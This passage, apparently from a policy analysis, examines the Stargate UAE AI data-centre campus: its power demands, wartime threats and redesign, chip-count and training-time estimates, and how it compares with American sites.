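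Emirati electricity demand peaks in summer because of air conditioning, while a data center's load is fairly steady, so the campus would take a smaller share of demand on an August afternoon than in January. But a utility has to build enough plants to meet the peak, and a constant 5 GW load would add at least 5 GW to that peak, since cooling the computers takes more power in hot weather. Batteries can store daytime solar power for use at night, but not winter solar power for use in summer.

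In 2023, before the campus was announced, EWEC forecast that peak demand on its system would rise from 16.4 GW in 2022 to 24.3 GW in 2030, according to MEES (2023). A constant 5 GW load from the campus would make that 7.9 GW increase nearly two-thirds larger. If the campus ran below full load on average, it would use less fuel, but it would require fewer power plants only if the operators agreed to cut their use at peak times.

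In March 2026, Wood Mackenzie forecast that all data centers in the UAE would use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from about 3 TWh in 2025. The extra 3 TWh is equivalent to a constant load of about 340 MW. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE and Microsoft's 200 MW could together use all of that. Wood Mackenzie therefore either expected almost no other new capacity to be running by 2030 or left most of the campus out of its forecast.

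### The attacks and the threat to Stargate UAE

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Tehran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, including the UAE. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In July, after Iran said it had fired missiles at two Amazon sites in Bahrain, satellite images showed damage to both.

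In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. It included a map of the supposed location, captioned with a boast that Iran could see everything. Reuters confirmed with two unnamed sources that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war.

Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported damage to Stargate UAE. People who spoke to Bloomberg said work continued through the war, with measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting. Abdulaziz Alobaidli, a director general at Abu Dhabi's Department of Energy, told The National in August that the attacks had neither damaged its assets nor interrupted supply. His department oversees the electricity system, so he has an interest in calling it resilient, but a large power cut would have been hard to hide.

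The risk remains because Iran and the United States exchanged further strikes around the start of September. The damage to Amazon's sites also shows that civilian data centers can be attacked.

### The reported redesign

On 11 September 2026 Reuters reported, citing six unnamed people, that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5 GW campus because of the war. Four of them said the project would now probably be a network of data centers across the country. They included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives.

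Construction of the first part will probably continue at the present site, with some changes to protect it from air attacks. Officials are considering putting some of the later data centers underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert but has mountains in the northern and northeastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. The redesign also includes missile and drone interceptors and electronic jamming, and is likely to add blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

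G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the project's details were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. This does not contradict the report, because the first 200 MW can go ahead as planned while officials revise the plans for the rest, and G42 did not say that the 5 GW would stay on one site. The Emirati technology ministry, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond to Reuters, and SoftBank declined to comment.

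Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a final plan, or how the changes might affect costs and completion dates. The report is good evidence that a review is taking place, because several people in different positions described it, but weaker evidence of the outcome, since the plan could still change.

Spreading the computing across more sites would limit how much of it one attack could destroy, but would also make it harder to train a single AI model on all of it. Each new site would need its own grid connection, cooling and protection, and air defenses would have more places to cover. Building underground would add excavation costs and make it harder to remove heat. These changes would probably make the remaining 4 GW slower and more expensive to build, but they might make foreign tenants more willing to sign up.

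## What the capacity means in chips and computing power

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE can power roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the full 1 GW can power about 500,000. With 100,000 chips, OpenAI could do the computation for a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less computation than that. The largest American sites already have four to five times as much power as the first 200 MW.

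### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips a site can run is its facility power divided by the power that each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server, the cooling and the electrical losses:

chips = facility power ÷ power per chip

A GB300 chip draws up to 1.4 kW, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification page by a chip research firm. Nvidia mounts 72 of these chips in a rack with other processors, memory and networking. The analyst firm TrendForce puts the whole rack at about 140 kW, or 1.94 kW per chip. Other computing equipment in the building adds about 14%, by the ratio in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which brings IT power to 2.2 kW per chip. For operators other than the hyperscalers, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.4 at peak load. That gives a facility power of about 3.1 kW per chip:

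1.94 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 3.1

Two estimates from May 2025 were based on about 2 kW per chip. Reuters, in a story carried by Gulf Today, divided 200 MW by TrendForce's figure of 140 kW per rack and got about 1,400 racks, or 100,000 chips. Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research organization RAND, calculated that 5 GW would be enough for 2.5 million of Nvidia's earlier B200 chips, according to Fast Company Middle East's *UAE to build largest AI infrastructure facility outside the US*.

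Reuters' calculation leaves no power for cooling, so it makes sense only if the 200 MW is IT power. Even then, its result is about 10% too high. Heim's estimate is reasonable for facility power, because a B200 itself draws only about 1 kW.

| Planned capacity | At 2 kW per chip | GB300s, if the figure is IT power (2.2 kW) | GB300s, if the figure is facility power (3.1 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 100,000 | 90,000 | 64,000 |
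| 1 GW | 500,000 | 450,000 | 320,000 |
| 5 GW | 2.5 million | 2.3 million | 1.6 million |

Stargate UAE's figures probably measure IT power, so 2 kW per chip is close enough for round numbers. At that rate, the first 200 MW would power about 100,000 GB300s. Epoch AI puts the computing power of the first 200 MW at the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, which is also about 100,000 GB300s, though it may have started from the same published chip count. Chavez assigned 100,000 GB300s to the whole 1 GW cluster, but that would mean 10 kW per chip, so the number almost certainly applies to the first 200 MW.

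At 2 kW per chip, the reported national quota of 500,000 chips a year would fill 1 GW of capacity each year, and G42's share of 100,000 would fill 200 MW. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026) describes the quota as 500,000 H100s, which would equal only about 200,000 GB300s in computing power. However, other accounts refer to Nvidia's most advanced chips, which did not include the H100 in 2025.

### How much the November 2025 approval covers

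G42 has approval to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, which would need about 70 MW if "GB300" means one AI processor and about 140 MW if it means two. The name is ambiguous because Nvidia sells a Grace Blackwell "superchip" that combines one general-purpose processor with two AI processors, so 35,000 superchips would contain 70,000 AI processors.

The Commerce Department referred to "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)" without defining the unit. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) took this to mean 35,000 processors. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry usually mean single AI processors when they quote chip counts for these systems. The lower figure, 70 MW, is therefore much more likely, though BIS has not confirmed it.

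Seventy megawatts is about a third of the first 200 MW, so G42 could not have filled both buildings under that approval alone. The July 2026 exemption lifted the limit.

### How long a training run would take

Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations. Nvidia lists a GB300 rack at 360 petaFLOPS in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. One petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia's headline figures usually assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and that most training runs don't use, so the realistic peak is half as high:

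360 ÷ 72 ÷ 2 = 2.5 petaFLOPS per chip

Chips also spend time waiting for data and for each other. If they reach 40% of their peak, which is a reasonable assumption for a large run, each chip does 10^15 useful operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 then does 10^20 per second, and a run of 10^26 operations takes a million seconds:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days

The chips are twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so the same run would take about six days at the same utilization. In BF16, the run would take 23 days at 20% utilization, and G42's 35,000 chips would need about 33 days at 40%.

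*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The first 200 MW would therefore be large enough to train a leading model. But developers also need computing power for experiments, failed runs and serving customers, so a company with 100,000 chips could not release a new model every 12 days.

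### Why 5 GW will not mean 2.5 million B200s

Khazna will fill the campus over several years, and OpenAI and other tenants will probably install whatever chips are current when each building opens. Newer chips often draw more power, so a gigawatt can power fewer of them. If a future chip needed 4 kW including overheads, 5 GW would power 1.25 million of them, half of Heim's number, though they could still do more work in total.

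Epoch AI accounts for this improvement in its forecast for Stargate UAE. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Part of Stargate UAE | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW, December 2026 | 253,000 | About 1,270 |
| Other 800 MW, by January 2028 | 1,768,000 | About 2,210 |

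Epoch AI thus expects the later buildings to deliver about 75% more computing power per watt than the first two. At the first two buildings' rate, 5 GW would provide the computing power of 6.3 million H100s, and at the later buildings' rate, 11 million. Chips installed after 2028 would probably raise the total further.

SemiAnalysis notes that the GB300 is no faster than the older GB200 in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia used the extra power for memory and 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models.

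### Comparison with American sites and the world total

Three American data centers lead Epoch AI's November ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, was running about 1,037 MW of IT power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was running 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, 824 MW. Epoch AI listed no running capacity for Stargate UAE. Once its first 200 MW starts, Stargate UAE will have about a fifth of New Carlisle's present capacity and a quarter of Abilene's.

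The 1 GW is a plan, so the fair comparison is with the planned final size of other sites.

| Site | Planned IT power | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | 2028 |

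Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The sites at the top of the ranking could therefore change order, but Stargate UAE would probably remain below them.

A 5 GW campus would have more than twice the planned capacity of Fairwater Wisconsin. However, Epoch AI includes a planned data center only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely. The other 4 GW in Abu Dhabi doesn't meet that standard. Some American projects that have been announced but not started also have larger planned capacities than those in this table.

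A delay would lower the site's rank among AI data centers. The computing power of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a site that opened a year late would open when the largest data center had about three times the computing power it had on the planned opening date.

Manufacturers had sold chips with the computing power of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during that year. If it has since doubled or tripled, the first 200 MW will be about half a percent of that stock when it opens. If growth continues at either rate, Stargate UAE's full 1 GW would be between 1% and 2.5% of the stock at the start of 2028.

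### One site or several

The reported plan to spread the later data centers around the country matters more for training than for serving users. During training, chips repeatedly exchange their results, and slow links leave them idle. Distance within the UAE is a minor problem. Abu Dhabi and Fujairah are about 210 km apart, and light travels that far through fiber in about a millisecond. The harder problem is providing enough cable capacity to carry the results of hundreds of thousands of chips.

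Companies already train AI models across several buildings and campuses. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, describes this as a growing focus and points to Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus. The UAE could do the same if it paid for the connections between sites.

The campus may not need to be on a single site to train large models. An industry executive and another person briefed on the plans told Reuters that they expected work on the 1 GW of Stargate UAE to continue at the present site, and 200 MW of that could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 12 days. If the campus's other 4 GW were split into eight sites of 500 MW, each could hold about 250,000 chips and complete a run of that size on its own. Dispersal would rule out only much larger runs, and only if the links between the sites were poor.

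Serving users is easier to divide among sites, since one rack or a small group of racks can answer a request without the rest of the cluster. Using several sites would also let an operator move customers to another site after an attack or a power cut.

### Whether the campus moves frontier computing abroad

Powers argues that the Gulf states, long investors in American technology, have begun to bring critical parts of its infrastructure within their borders. This would move a large share of frontier computing (the computing behind the most capable models) to the UAE only if most of the 5 GW opened soon and leading developers used it. So far only OpenAI has committed, and only to the 1 GW.

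Stargate UAE would be a modest share even of OpenAI's computing capacity. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. If that doubled or tripled in each of the next two years, OpenAI would have between 7.6 and 17 GW at the start of 2028, and Stargate UAE's 1 GW would be between 6% and 13% of the total.

It is also disputed whether sending chips to Abu Dhabi reduces the number in the United States. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) argues that the deal adds to the computing power available to American companies, because the Gulf has electricity and capital while American data centers are running into the limits of the grid. This is right if electricity is scarcer than chips, but if chips are scarcer, each one shipped to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for the United States. The quota is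 large enough for this to matter, since a full year's 500,000 GB300s would equal about 9% of the AI computing power that the world added in 2025.

Computing power can be called "abroad" because of where the machines are, who owns them or who operates them. At Stargate UAE, only the operators are clearly American. The Emirati government could cut the power or seize the buildings, but to train its own frontier model there, it would also need software and expertise that the American operators control.

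Model theft is a risk even if the campus has only a small share of the world's computing, so security matters from the day the first 200 MW starts operating. Patel and colleagues point out that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up only a few terabytes. A single GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of chip memory, so it could hold a complete frontier model.

### Whether it mainly serves the region

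The U.S. Department of Commerce presented the campus as a regional base. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said Stargate UAE would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced models. In October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes.

At recent levels of use, the UAE's residents would need only a small fraction of this capacity. OpenAI's 1.9 GW served around a billion people and also covered its research, or about 1.9 watts per user. At that rate, the UAE's roughly 11 million residents would need about 20 MW, a tenth of the first block. The full 5 GW would serve about 2.6 billion people.

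The regional reading therefore requires large exports, much heavier use per person, or both. Heavier use is plausible, because AI agents that work for hours need far more computing than a chatbot that answers a question. If every resident used ten times the 2025 average, the UAE alone could use all of the first 200 MW. Exports are less certain, since India, Saudi Arabia and other countries in range are building their own data centers.

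Being close to users gives the campus only a small advantage. Even over 3,200 km, the 16-millisecond delay is barely noticeable when an answer takes several seconds to generate. Rules that keep government or medical data in the country are a stronger reason to use local machines, but similar rules elsewhere would keep other countries' data out of the campus.

The GB300's improvements in memory and 4-bit arithmetic suit serving users, which is weak evidence that this will be the site's main use. The same chips can also train models, and OpenAI could switch them between the two tasks within days. Only OpenAI's contracts and its actual use of the site could show which task dominates, and it has published neither.

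### Whether matching investment preserves the American lead

If the UAE finances equally large data centers in the United States, as it has promised, the US lead in gigawatts would stay the same, but the US share of the two countries' combined capacity would shrink. For example, if the United States had 20 GW and the UAE had none, and each then added 5 GW, the United States would still be 20 GW ahead, but its share would fall from 100% to 83%.

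The promise also helps only if it leads to data centers that nobody would have built otherwise. Powers reports that MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI investor, joined a $40 billion purchase of the American company Aligned Data Centers. The purchase might count as investment under the White House's wording, but buying an existing company does not in itself add capacity. G42's American operations are closer to the promise. In May 2025 Patel and colleagues counted a 10 MW data center in Texas and a 70 MW campus in New York that could pass 200 MW in 2026, enough to match the first block of Stargate UAE.

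The American lead over the UAE doesn't depend on the promise of matching data centers. The five largest planned American sites add up to about 9.1 GW, roughly nine times the planned capacity of Stargate UAE, and five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Washington is worried about the American lead over China. The campus adds to that lead if American companies control the machines and keep Chinese customers out, wherever the matching data centers are.

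Computing power is also only part of that lead. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that recent growth in model capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting results from the same hardware. A country's share of the world's chips is therefore a poor measure of its share of the best AI. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new methods.

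The first 200 MW will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, but each improvement in training methods will let the same 100,000 chips produce a more capable model. The chips' operator will benefit only if it has access to those methods. OpenAI has that access, but G42 may not.
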